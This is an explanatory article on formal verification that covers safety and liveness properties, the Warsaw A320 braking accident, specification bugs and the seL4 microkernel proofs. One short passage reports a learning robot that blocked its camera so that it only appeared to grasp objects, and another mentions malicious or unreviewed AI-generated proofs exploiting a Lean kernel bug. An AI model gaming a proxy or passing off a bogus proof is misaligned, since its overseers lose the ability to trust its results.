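# Formal verification of safety properties: the gap between intuitive requirements and formal specifications

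## What a formal proof about a system establishes

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precise description of correct behaviour. Engineers have applied it to microchips, communication protocols, spacecraft controllers and the software of the storm surge barrier that protects the port of Rotterdam. The description, called the *specification*, is written in a formal language. The *implementation* is the system itself, for instance a program. A *requirement* is what people want of the system, stated in ordinary words, such as "cars must not collide at this junction". Nobody can prove directly that a system meets a requirement. Somebody first has to turn the requirement into a formula, and the proof then shows that the system satisfies that formula.

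A formal proof is also about a model M, a mathematical description of the system that consists of a set of states, the states in which it may start, and the steps that lead from one state to the next. A *run* of M is an endless sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows the steps. (If the system halts, its last state repeats forever.) Let φ be a formula that is true of some runs and false of others. The notation M ⊨ φ means that every run of M satisfies φ. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a standard textbook, treats this as set inclusion: when each state is described only by the facts that hold in it, the runs of M form a subset of the runs that φ allows.

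A formal proof that M ⊨ φ establishes that a mathematical model M satisfies a formal specification φ. It does not establish that M matches the physical machine or that φ captures how people want the machine to behave. Baier and Katoen accordingly treat correctness as relative to a specification, and any result as only as good as the model.

### Two traffic lights

Two roads cross, and each has a light that is either red or green. The controller has two moves. Move *a* turns light 1 green and light 2 red, and is possible only when light 1 is red and light 2 is green. Move *b* does the reverse. The rule is "never both green", which in temporal logic becomes

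□ ¬(green₁ ∧ green₂)

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic ("and" ∧, "not" ¬). The box □ means "always", in this state and every later one, and the diamond ◇ means "eventually", in this state or a later one. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) writes the same rule as `[](at_most_one_green)` in TLA+, a specification language for systems with many parts running at once.

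The check starts with light 1 red and light 2 green. Only move *a* is possible, and it leads to light 1 green and light 2 red. From there only *b* is possible, and it leads back to the first state. The rule holds in both reachable states, so M ⊨ φ for runs of any length. If each light could instead switch at any time, then from both red, light 1 could turn green, followed by light 2, which would break the rule. This three-state route is a *counterexample*, which an engineer can replay to find the fault.

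If the original controller is changed only to start with both lights red, neither move can ever happen, because move *a* requires light 2 to be green and move *b* requires light 1 to be green. Both lights stay red forever. Baier and Katoen give this mistake as an example of deadlock. The rule "never both green" holds in the only state the controller can reach, so the proof still succeeds even though nobody can cross the junction.

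The formula also allows stranger runs, such as those in which both lights are dark half the time or light 1 shows red and green together forever. The formula excludes only runs in which both lights are green at once, so none of this is a flaw in the proof.

### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

"Never both green" is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety" because any violation must be evident from a finite part of a run. Once both lights have been green together, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines P as a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite segment that cannot be extended to a run in P.

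A violation of a safety property may not be visible in a single state. For example, a cash machine should pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. A snapshot of the machine paying out does not show whether the customer did so, but the execution up to that moment does, so the requirement is still a safety property.

The stuck controller lacks a *liveness property*: something good eventually happens. For the junction, the natural one is

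□◇ green₁ ∧ □◇ green₂

or "at every moment, each light will still turn green at some later time". The stuck controller violates this, but nobody could establish the violation by watching it. After an hour of red the light might yet turn green. That is how Alpern and Schneider define liveness: every finite stretch of a run, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

A requirement that each light "eventually" turns green sets no deadline, so a light that turns green once a century satisfies it. With a deadline, such as "each light turns green at least every two minutes", it becomes a safety property, because two minutes of red are enough to violate it. Much of what people would call responsiveness is therefore safety in the technical sense, as long as the requirement specifies a time limit.

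Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite openings can all be continued into P, and let L contain every run that is in P or outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. S is a safety property. L is a liveness property because every finite opening has a continuation in L. If the opening can be continued into P, that continuation is in L. If it can't, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. For example, a program that computes an answer is correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and it does stop (liveness). Under the safety condition alone, a program that loops forever would count as correct.

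Some requirements are not properties of single runs. For example, refuting "secrets do not affect what outsiders see" requires comparing what an outsider sees in two runs that differ in the secret. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called a property of a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Formally, a hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of runs, and a system whose set of runs is T satisfies **H** when T is a member of **H**.

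Engineers often prove something about an abstract design and then build a more detailed version whose runs are a subset of the design's runs, a step known as *refinement*. Any property that holds for every single run of the design also holds for every run of the refined version, but hyperproperties may not carry over. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and the design leaves open which. Its possible outputs are therefore the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate refinement, but it reveals the secret.

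### How the tools work

A *model checker* automates the check done by hand in the traffic-light example. It starts from the initial states, follows every possible step, records the states it visits, and tests the formula in each. If a state fails, the tool prints the path that led there. For an "always" rule, the work grows in proportion to the number of reachable states and steps. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system. For example, n independent two-colour lights have 2ⁿ states. In 2008 Baier and Katoen put the limit at 10⁸ to 10⁹ states for tools that list them one by one. Tools that exploit regularities in a particular system could handle far more, in one case a model of a train with 10⁴⁷⁶ states.

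An *automated solver* works on formulas and does not need to list states. A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true, and an SMT solver, such as Z3, does the same for formulas that also contain things like arithmetic. To prove "never both green", an engineer uses the solver to look for a state that obeys the rule and leads in one step to a state that breaks it. In the controller above, every move turns some light red, so no such pair of states exists. Since the starting state also obeys the rule, it follows by induction that the rule always holds.

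The method can raise false alarms. Suppose a simpler controller starts with one light red and the other green, and both lights swap colour at every tick. The solver will return the pair "both red, then both green", although the lights are never both red. The engineer then has to prove a stronger rule, "exactly one light is green", which implies the original. Finding such stronger rules is much of the work in verifying real software.

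In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a person or program writes the proof in a formal language, and the assistant checks each step. Large programs may help find the proof, but a small component called the *kernel* checks it, so a bug in the search code should waste time but not produce a false theorem. Proof assistants require the most work but can prove the most general results. A model checker can examine a junction of four roads, then one of five, while a proof in Lean can cover junctions with any number of roads.

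### Proof and testing

A proof shows that a system is correct for all inputs, while a test shows this only for the inputs it runs, by comparing the output with the expected one. Even a tiny program can have too many inputs to test. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years.

Errors are harder to find by testing when they depend on timing. Baier and Katoen describe three small processes that share a number x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, one subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and one resets x to 0 when it equals 200. Even if x starts between 0 and 200, it can reach −1, though the checks seem to prevent this. If x is 200, the subtracting process can check that x is above 0, but before it subtracts, the resetting process can set x to 0. The subtraction then makes x −1. A tester could run the program for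 a long time without hitting that order of events, while a model checker tries every order. Model checking found five previously unknown errors in one module of the controller on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found, and the bug froze part of the software during a flight experiment.

Testing exercises the real system, which no proof can do. A test can reveal a fault in a chip even when a theorem about the chip's design is true.

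### From the requirement to the machine

Several steps separate what people want from what a machine does, and a proof covers only some of them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, describes nearly the same steps as the table below and identifies a substantial difficulty for formal methods at each one.

| Link | For the traffic lights | Activity that examines it |
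| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement to specification | Does "never both green" capture "no collisions, and everyone gets across"? | Validation |
| Specification to implementation | Can the controller ever show two greens? | Verification |
| Implementation to physical system | Do the lamps, the wiring and the drivers behave as the model assumes? | Validation |

*Verification* shows that an implementation meets its specification. *Validation* checks whether the specification and its assumptions match the requirement and the world. The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the two as "are we building the thing right?" and "are we building the right thing?"

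Only verification can end in a proof, because requirements and physical objects such as lamps are not mathematical objects. Some requirements are never expressed as a formula. Wayne gives the example of an app that recognises birds, where there is nothing to prove without a formal definition of a bird. The same difficulty arises with neural networks.

The link to the physical system can fail even when every theorem is true. For the earlier controller, whose lights swap colour at every tick, the proof depends on the lights starting in opposite colours. This is an *environment assumption*, something the proof assumes about the hardware, users or physical world. If a power cut resets both lamps to red, the next tick turns both green. In addition, "never both green" prevents collisions only if drivers stop at red, which they may not do after waiting twenty minutes at a stuck light.

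When engineers write M by hand, as they usually do in TLA+, the proof is about their design, and the code may differ from it. Proving properties of the code itself closes this further gap but takes much more work.

### The trusted base

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the theorem statement and the definitions it uses, the machine model (a mathematical account of how the programming language or the processor behaves), and the proof checker. A proof about an operating-system kernel such as seL4 depends on all of these. Keeping the checker small makes that part of the base short enough for people to inspect.

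Small checkers still have bugs. On 28 July 2026 a release note from Lean (2026) disclosed that a malicious program could get Lean's kernel to accept a proof of "False", a false statement from which any theorem follows. The usual remedy is to run several kernels written by different programmers because, as slides from Lean (2026) explain, disagreement between them exposes bugs that none would catch alone. But according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a bogus result about the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which had an unrelated bug.

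The episode gives little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. The bug was in the kernel's code rather than in Lean's logic, and triggering it required bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. It matters more when a proof's author may be trying to cheat, and the Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For these, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in isolation, compares the theorem statement with a trusted copy, and checks the result with several kernels.

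Using more proof checkers makes it less likely that a false theorem is accepted, as does verifying a checker itself, which Carneiro has begun to do in *Lean4Lean*. But neither helps when a theorem is true but about the wrong thing. The Lean manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. It advises anyone in doubt to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

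## From a safety requirement to a formula

A requirement is about the world, and a computer has contact with only a small part of the world. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked out the consequences with the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. It has a coin slot, a rotating barrier and an electric lock, and a small computer operates the lock. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. If *entries* and *coins* stand for the numbers so far, the requirement R is

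□ (entries ≤ coins)

The computer cannot enforce this formula directly. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when the visitor passes through. It controls only when the turnstile locks and unlocks, and visitors decide when to pay and push.

Jackson and Zave therefore separate R from the specification S, which must meet three conditions. S may refer only to events that the machine shares with its surroundings, so it can't refer to entries. It may constrain only events that the machine controls, so it can't require anyone to insert a coin. And it must make each action depend on past events, because the machine has no information about future ones.

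Facts about the world close the distance between S and R. If W stands for these environment assumptions, the aim is to find an S such that

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. Even a proof that the computer meets S guarantees R only if W is true.

For the turnstile, W includes the facts that a visitor must push before entering and that the next visitor can't push until the first is through. Entries therefore never exceed pushes. If S keeps pushes from exceeding coins, then entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins, and R follows. S must be stricter than R because nothing can stop a visitor who has already pushed.

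To keep pushes from outnumbering coins, the computer must lock the barrier after the last paid push and before the next one. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the visitor's entry, and at least 10 more before anyone can push again. S therefore requires the computer to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the last paid push. If the damping wears out and a visitor gets through in 300 milliseconds, a computer that locks after 700 still satisfies S, but a second visitor can enter without paying.

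The symbols also need to be linked to the world. Jackson and Zave do this with *designations*, plain-language rules for recognising what each symbol stands for, such as "a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry". Designations also set the scope of the problem. Without them, the developers might wonder whether the requirement is about the zoo's profits, and whether they could meet it by recommending that the zoo sell its land.

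### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the 64 passengers and one of the six crew died. The official Polish report, in a transcript from the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the conditions for using the plane's braking devices and a second-by-second record of the landing.

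Two of these devices are dangerous in flight. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. The requirement is that they work only on the ground, but pilots also need them to work whenever the plane is on the ground and they have selected them. For the reversers, with ↔ meaning "exactly when", R becomes

□ (reverse ↔ selected ∧ on_ground)

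where *reverse* means that the system lets the reversers deploy. The computer has no direct way to sense *on_ground*. It relies on a switch in the shock-absorbing strut of each main landing gear, which closes only under a load of at least 6,300 kg. Let *left* and *right* mean that the respective switch is closed. The plane's actual rule, S, was

□ (reverse ↔ selected ∧ left ∧ right)

and the assumption W that connects it to the requirement is

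□ (on_ground ↔ left ∧ right)

If W is true, *on_ground* can replace *left ∧ right* in S, and the result is R. The flight recorder shows what happened instead.

| Time | Metres along the 2,800 m runway | Event | Both switches closed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:33:48 | 770 | Right main gear touches down | No |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 | Nose gear touches down | No |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 | Crew selects full reverse thrust | No |
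| 15:33:57 | 1,525 | Left main gear registers touchdown | Yes |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 | Spoilers reach full extension | Yes |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full power | Yes |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 | Plane leaves the runway at 72 knots | Not given |

At 15:33:52 the crew had selected reverse thrust and the plane was rolling along the runway, but the left switch was open. In that state S requires the reversers to stay locked, and they did. R requires them to deploy. Since S held and R failed, W must have been false. The left gear touched down nine seconds after the right, and the plane covered 755 metres of runway in that time. The crew had no way to override the lock.

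The wings were still carrying much of the plane's weight. The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had flown the approach faster than usual in case they lost airspeed. In his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, Ladkin explains that if the expected loss never comes, the extra speed leaves the plane buoyant over the runway. The plane first touched down at about 151 knots, rather than the roughly 130 appropriate for its weight. It was also banking to the right against a crosswind, which brought the right gear down first. Closing both switches takes 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the plane's weight, and that load did not settle evenly on the struts until the plane had slowed to 136 knots.

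Only half of W failed. "If both switches are closed, the plane is on the ground" remained true, and together with S it guarantees that the reversers never deploy in the air. The converse, "if the plane is on the ground, both switches are closed", was false, and braking on landing depended on it. The designers had protected the plane well against deploying its reversers in the air, but in doing so had exposed it to the danger of not braking properly on landing.

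If *on_ground* meant that each strut carries 6,300 kg, W would be true by definition and R would follow from S. But R would no longer express what the pilots wanted, which was to stop a plane already rolling towards an embankment.

The spoilers could also unlock if both main wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, but this failed too. Van Lamsweerde writes in *From Worlds to Machines* that the accident may have resulted from the false assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. Tyres that slide on a film of water, as these did, need not turn with the plane. That explanation fits the wheel brakes, which also depended on wheel speed and started about four seconds after the left gear touched down. It doesn't account for the reversers, whose condition involved only the struts.

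The A320 manual for flight crews obscured the difference between an event and its detection by sensors. It listed "touch down" of the main landing gear as a condition for the spoilers to extend, but the actual condition was that the system had sensed a touchdown. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, recommends listing every variable that represents something in the environment and adding a second one with the prefix "sensed-". Whoever writes the specification then has to state the assumption that connects the two variables.

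An engineer could also change S so that either switch is enough. If the right strut was still compressed when the crew selected reverse thrust, the reversers would have unlocked about 400 metres earlier. But one strut can compress during a bounce, with the plane back in the air a moment later, so this rule would weaken the protection against reverse thrust in flight.

The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and said the design had affected the crew's actions. The pilots landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit and touched down far along the runway, when they could still have aborted the landing. Assumptions about people belong in W too. Van Lamsweerde calls them *expectations*, because the machine can't enforce them and somebody may have to write procedures that do. The procedures in this case differed, with Airbus's manual allowing 15 knots of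 extra approach speed in windshear and Lufthansa's allowing 20.

### How a formula can miss the requirement

At Warsaw an assumption was wrong, but the specification itself can also be wrong, often because it is too weak. Suppose a program is required to sort lists, and the specification is "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, gives the example of a delivery robot that had stopped moving and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Its developers had probably never considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

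A specification is vacuous if its condition never arises. For example, if the rule is "whenever the pressure exceeds 10 bar, the valve opens", but the model of the boiler keeps the pressure below 5 bar, a controller that never opens the valve satisfies the rule. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they imply every statement, including the requirement R. Van Lamsweerde therefore adds to Jackson and Zave's entailment the condition that the specification, the assumptions and the known facts about the world must be consistent.

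A specification can also be too strong. If the zoo's turnstile had to admit one visitor after each coin before accepting another, a teacher couldn't pay for a whole class at once. Jackson and Zave's customer also wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter. No machine can meet this requirement literally, since a police cordon might keep visitors out, or visitors might change their minds. Jackson and Zave weaken it to "the machine will not prevent them from entering". Some specifications are logically impossible to meet. For example, no program can satisfy "for every list, return its largest member", because an empty list has no largest member.

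People tend to notice when a specification is impossible to meet, because the proof fails, but when a specification is too weak or vacuous, the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

Engineers often replace something they can't measure with something they can. Van Lamsweerde describes a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't sense what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up to power it, and the brake comes off although the driver hasn't touched the accelerator. The reasoning from engine speed to the driver's intention was valid, but it relied on the false assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator.

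Proxies are even less reliable when a system learns to score well on them. Hollander mentions a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to block the camera's view, so that it only appeared to have grasped them. In the car, the proxy diverged from the intention by accident, but training is likely to reinforce any divergent behaviour that earns a higher score.

Finally, the chosen logic may be unable to express the requirement. Wayne goes through several such cases for TLA+:

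- **Several steps:** "pressing delete and then undo restores the original" involves two steps, while TLA+ safety properties cover a single state or a single step.
- **Possibility:** "this game can be won" requires only that some run end in a win, while TLA+ properties must hold for every run.
- **Several runs:** "power-saving mode never uses more energy than normal mode" compares two runs, which makes it a hyperproperty.
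- **Real time:** TLA+ has an order of events but no built-in seconds.
- **Percentiles:** "95% of responses arrive within 5 milliseconds" is a statement about how often something happens.

Some of these limits have workarounds. An engineer can store the system's history in an extra variable, which turns a claim about two steps into a claim about one state. One model can also run two copies of a phone side by side, taking the same actions in different modes, so that a single run contains the comparison. Ladkin notes that TLA, the logic behind TLA+, can handle time limits, such as the A320's rule about a thrust lever that stays forward for at least three seconds. The usual method is to make the clock part of the state.

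Each workaround makes the specification longer and adds another place for a mistake. Percentiles require probabilities as well as a new variable, because the models described so far record which steps are possible but not how likely they are. Somebody must supply those probabilities, which are a further assumption about the world. No workaround helps with words such as "pedestrian" or "harm", which, like "bird", have no accepted formal definition.

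### Which systems have a natural specification

All this assumes that a correct formula exists, which is doubtful for most software according to *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients. In the essay's thought experiment, hostile aliens demand verified software. If they demanded a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, humanity could deliver it at enormous expense, because researchers have already verified a compiler, but nobody would know what to prove about a web browser. The essay's hypothesis is that once a good specification exists, verifying the system is "not difficult, merely expensive".

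The essay lists five characteristics that the most useful specifications often have. They are mathematically clean, meaning they can be written with a fairly simple set of mathematical ideas. They are easy to reason about, so people can study the specification in place of the system. They are encapsulated, with a clear boundary between the inside and outside of the system. Designers and users broadly agree on them. They are stable, changing little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system cores) have specifications that fit this description well, and they are also formal verification's main successes.

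A compiler meets all five criteria, a user interface partly meets them, and a recommender, such as the software that picks the next video on a website, meets hardly any.

| Criterion | Compiler | User interface | Recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematically clean | The output program does only what the source program allows | Only for parts, such as "undo restores the document" | "People are glad they watched it" has no accepted formula |
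| Easy to reason about | Programmers can study the source and ignore the machine code | A list of screens and buttons reveals little about whether people can use them | A formula for predicted clicks reveals little about what people will see |
| Encapsulated | Source code goes in and machine code comes out | Success depends on what users notice and expect | Suggestions change users' habits, which then change the suggestions |
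| Broadly agreed upon | Language standards settle most questions | Users differ over what is clear | Viewers, video makers and advertisers want different things |
| Stable under change | A new optimisation leaves it intact | A redesign can alter much of it | Tastes and business goals shift |

Systems in older kinds of engineering can also lack a clear boundary, as the recommender does. Hollander mentions planners who misjudged the capacity of a bridge to Malmö because they did not foresee how the bridge would change people's travel.

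The essay's best evidence is Galois's own attempt to formalise the PDF format. PDF was hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many working implementations. Users blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every reader program repairs faulty files, each slightly differently. In a large collection, Galois could confirm that some files were good and others malicious, but it could not classify most files. After several years of work with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, Galois had a formal specification that neither matched what real reader programs do nor settled what they should do.

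The main obstacle to specifying PDF was getting agreement on a definition. The essay lists parsers among its successes, so file formats can be described mathematically, and a company that controlled both the format and every program that reads it could impose a definition. The essay concedes that engineers could in principle start every system from a rigorous specification, but doubts that the benefits would usually justify the effort. It also concedes that today's natural specifications rest on half a century of work on the tools for writing them. The set of systems that can be specified may therefore grow, but new notation won't resolve conflicts over what a system should do, such as those between advertisers and viewers.

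### Proving part of what people want

A system without a complete specification can still have useful partial ones. Galois gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler includes a "borrow checker" that rejects code unless it can establish that the code makes no memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe". The checker works without a description of what the program is for. Memory safety meets all five criteria, even for a web browser. It is precise, hardly anyone objects to it, and it stays the same when the browser gains a new feature.

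Even a single test is a small specification. Wayne's example is that Max([1, 3, 2]) must equal 3, which any proposed Max function either satisfies or doesn't. Larger specifications cover more but have diminishing returns. Wayne argues in *using formal methods* that going from 95% correct to 99% takes much more work than going from 85% to 95%, so he aims for the range where effort improves correctness the most. The percentages are illustrative, but the difference in effort is why an engineer might stop well short of a full specification.

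The drawback is that a partial proof leaves other properties unproven. A memory-safe browser can still send a password to the wrong website. There is also no general way to tell how much a set of partial specifications has missed. Hollander, whose company sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, argues that initial requirements are always partial, and that the omissions are obvious once discovered but impossible to list in advance. He says developers who train a single network to drive often begin with little more than "imitate good human drivers, but drive even safer". They then add scenarios and checks one at a time, and these gradually become the specification.

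Language models also do better with small specifications than with complete ones. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, a December 2025 review by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan of tools that use these models, found more reliable results for single assertions about a line of code or a hardware signal than for full contracts, which describe everything a piece of code must do. One tool wrote hardware assertions with 89% correctness, while full contracts for Java programs often failed verification even when they looked right to a reader. Many of these results came from models like GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

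The review also identifies ambiguity in the original requirements as a critical problem, and better models will not necessarily remove it. When Galois asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, a typical answer is that they have never thought about that situation. A model can help identify the gap, but there is no correct formula until the client decides whether to allow the behaviour.

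## What was proved about the seL4 microkernel

Microkernels are on Galois's list of systems with a natural specification, and seL4 is the most thoroughly verified of them. A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all memory and devices. The hardware does not protect against mistakes in this mode, so a single bug can do any amount of damage. A *microkernel* contains only the code that has to run in privileged mode. It switches the processor between programs, passes messages between them and controls which memory each can use. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, and the kernel stops a fault in one from spreading to the others.

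Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in *seL4*, describe the proof their team in Australia completed in July 2009. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, while a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times larger. The difference matters because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, according to Heiser (2026), in an overview also titled *seL4*. A microkernel is still complex, however, because its parts depend so heavily on one another that nobody can verify them one at a time.

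The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind. It runs on a single processor core and handles interrupts only at a few chosen points, so little else can happen during an operation. It also leaves memory management to ordinary programs. To have the kernel create an object, a program must supply memory from its own share, and the team had to prove only that this mechanism works, however programs use it. A program can use a region of memory or a message channel only if it holds a *capability* for it, a token that identifies the object and grants certain rights over it.

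### From the specification to the machine code

The main theorem is *functional correctness*: the kernel does only what its specification allows, for every input. The proof works by refinement through several layers, each of which allows every behaviour of the layer below it. If A, E and C are the sets of runs of the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code, the team proved that

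C ⊆ E ⊆ A

The system call Yield shows what each layer contributes. A thread (a running program, or one of several activities within it) calls Yield to give up the rest of its turn, and the kernel then chooses what runs next. Suppose threads 1 and 2 have high priority, thread 3 has low priority, and thread 1 yields.

The *abstract specification* describes what the kernel does but not how. Its scheduling rule, only a few lines long, lets the kernel pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. After the call, the kernel may pick any of the three threads or the idle thread.

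The *executable specification* defines how the scheduler chooses a thread. The scheduler has a queue for each priority, searches from the highest priority down, and picks the first ready thread. Thread 1 has gone to the back of its queue, so thread 2 runs. The team first wrote this layer in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and ran real programs on it in a simulator. A tool then translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, the project's proof assistant.

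The *C code*, which the team wrote by hand for speed, stores each queue as a linked list, in which each thread's record holds the memory addresses of its neighbours. Thread 2 still runs next, but moving a thread between queues now means changing several addresses, and one wrong address could corrupt the kernel's memory. The proof has to show that every address the code uses is valid and that the links in each list point to the right neighbours.

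To connect two layers, the team defined a relation R between their states. For example, R links a set of ready threads in the upper layer to queues holding those threads in the lower one. If σ is an upper state and s a lower state, the team proved that

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then σ → σ′ for some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)

In the example, the lower layer's step is "run thread 2". The upper layer permits that step too, and the resulting states again correspond. By induction, the same holds for runs of any length. In the model, programs outside the kernel can change any memory they can access, in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

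If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, make it loop forever or inject code into it. But the abstract specification doesn't guarantee that any program ever gets the processor, because its scheduling rule allows a kernel that always runs the idle thread. The C code does follow priorities, because it also refines the executable specification, which requires this.

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler, GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, translated it correctly. For some processors, researchers have since removed this assumption without verifying GCC. A separate set of tools, including the solver Z3, proves that the kernel's machine code matches the C code's meaning in the functional correctness proof. These tools also catch cases where GCC interprets an ambiguous part of the C language differently from the proof.

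### What the proof cost and what it found

Klein and colleagues report that the team spent about 30 person-months designing, writing and testing the kernel, and about 20 person-years on the proof. Nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and the remaining 11 or so went into work specific to seL4.

| Layer | Size | Effort to write | Effort to prove that it refines the layer above |
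| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months | None |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell, or 13,000 of Isabelle | 24 person-months | 8 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 2 person-months | 3 person-years |

The first refinement step led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them fixed errors in algorithms or design, such as a missing check on a program's input, and the rest made the proof easier. The second step uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had been found by testing, early use and automatic code analysis. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or failures to update the code when the specification changed, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

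About 80% of the work in the first step went into *invariants*, facts that every kernel operation has to preserve. One invariant is that the kernel's records contain a capability that leads to each object in use. Because of this and related invariants, the kernel can tell whether a piece of memory is free by comparing a few addresses instead of searching the whole system. But the team had to prove that no kernel operation breaks them.

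Invariants are also why some changes to the kernel take much more work than others. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants about capabilities, and re-verification took about a person-year. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. The seL4 proofs have since grown from 200,000 lines to over a million.

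The developers still test verified code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that some tests check whether the specified behaviour is what the developers intended. The refinement proof can't do this validation.

### From "secure" to separate theorems

Functional correctness does not make seL4 secure for every purpose. Klein and colleagues pointed out that "secure" first needs a formal definition, which depends on the application, and that security involves the whole system, including its users. Researchers have since proved narrower properties of the specification: integrity, confidentiality and availability. Because the C code refines the specification, they could extend these results to the code.

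The integrity and confidentiality theorems start from a *policy*, a description of which components of a system may affect or inform which others. **Integrity** means that a component can change only what the policy lets it change. Suppose that the capabilities in state s conform to the policy, that component p is running, and that a kernel call leads from s to s′. Then for every piece of data x,

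x(s) ≠ x(s′) ⇒ the policy allows p to modify x

A companion theorem shows that the call can't give p more authority than the policy does, so the same reasoning applies to the next call. If a car's music player has no authority over the brake controller, nothing the player does can alter the controller's memory. Integrity does not stop the player from reading that memory, or from sending harmful messages to the controller if the policy lets it send messages there.

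**Confidentiality** is a form of *noninterference*, which means that what one part of a system does makes no difference to what another part can observe. seL4 enforces it between *domains*, groups of threads that take turns on the processor. Let s ≈ₚ t mean that domain p can observe no difference between states s and t. Suppose that the same domain d is running in both, at the same point in the schedule, and that one step leads from s to s′ and from t to t′. In simplified form, the theorem is

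if s ≈ₚ t, and also s ≈_d t whenever the policy lets d inform p, then s′ ≈ₚ t′

If the policy does not let d inform p, the second condition does not apply. The two states can then differ in any of d's secrets, and p still observes no difference after the step. Repeating the argument for each step extends the result to whole runs.

Confidentiality is a hyperproperty, so refinement may not preserve it. For example, if the abstract scheduling rule allows either thread 2 or thread 3 to run, a kernel could obey the rule but reveal a secret bit by using it to choose between them. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification before it could prove confidentiality in 2013.

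The kernel also had to change. Under priority scheduling, a high-priority program can signal 1 by staying busy and 0 by going to sleep, and a low-priority program can read the bit from whether it gets to run. The team added a scheduler that gives each domain fixed slots in a repeating timetable, whether or not the domain has work to do. Priorities matter only within a domain. The proof also excluded all interrupts except the timer's, because a device could otherwise interrupt one domain on behalf of another. Drivers therefore have to poll their devices.

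The fixed timetable made confidentiality hard to use in practice, because until 2026 developers had to compile a single timetable into the kernel for the system's whole lifetime. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, then added and verified a way to load new timetables while the system runs. For example, virtual machines can now have long slots while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

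Availability means that one program can't interfere with another's access to resources. This holds for memory because programs must supply the memory the kernel needs, so no program can exhaust a shared reserve. Availability alone does not ensure that a task meets a deadline. Engineers also need limits on how long kernel operations take, which researchers have derived only for particular processors.

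### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the environment assumptions.

| Subject | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. |
| Hardware | The processor matches the formal model, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions. |
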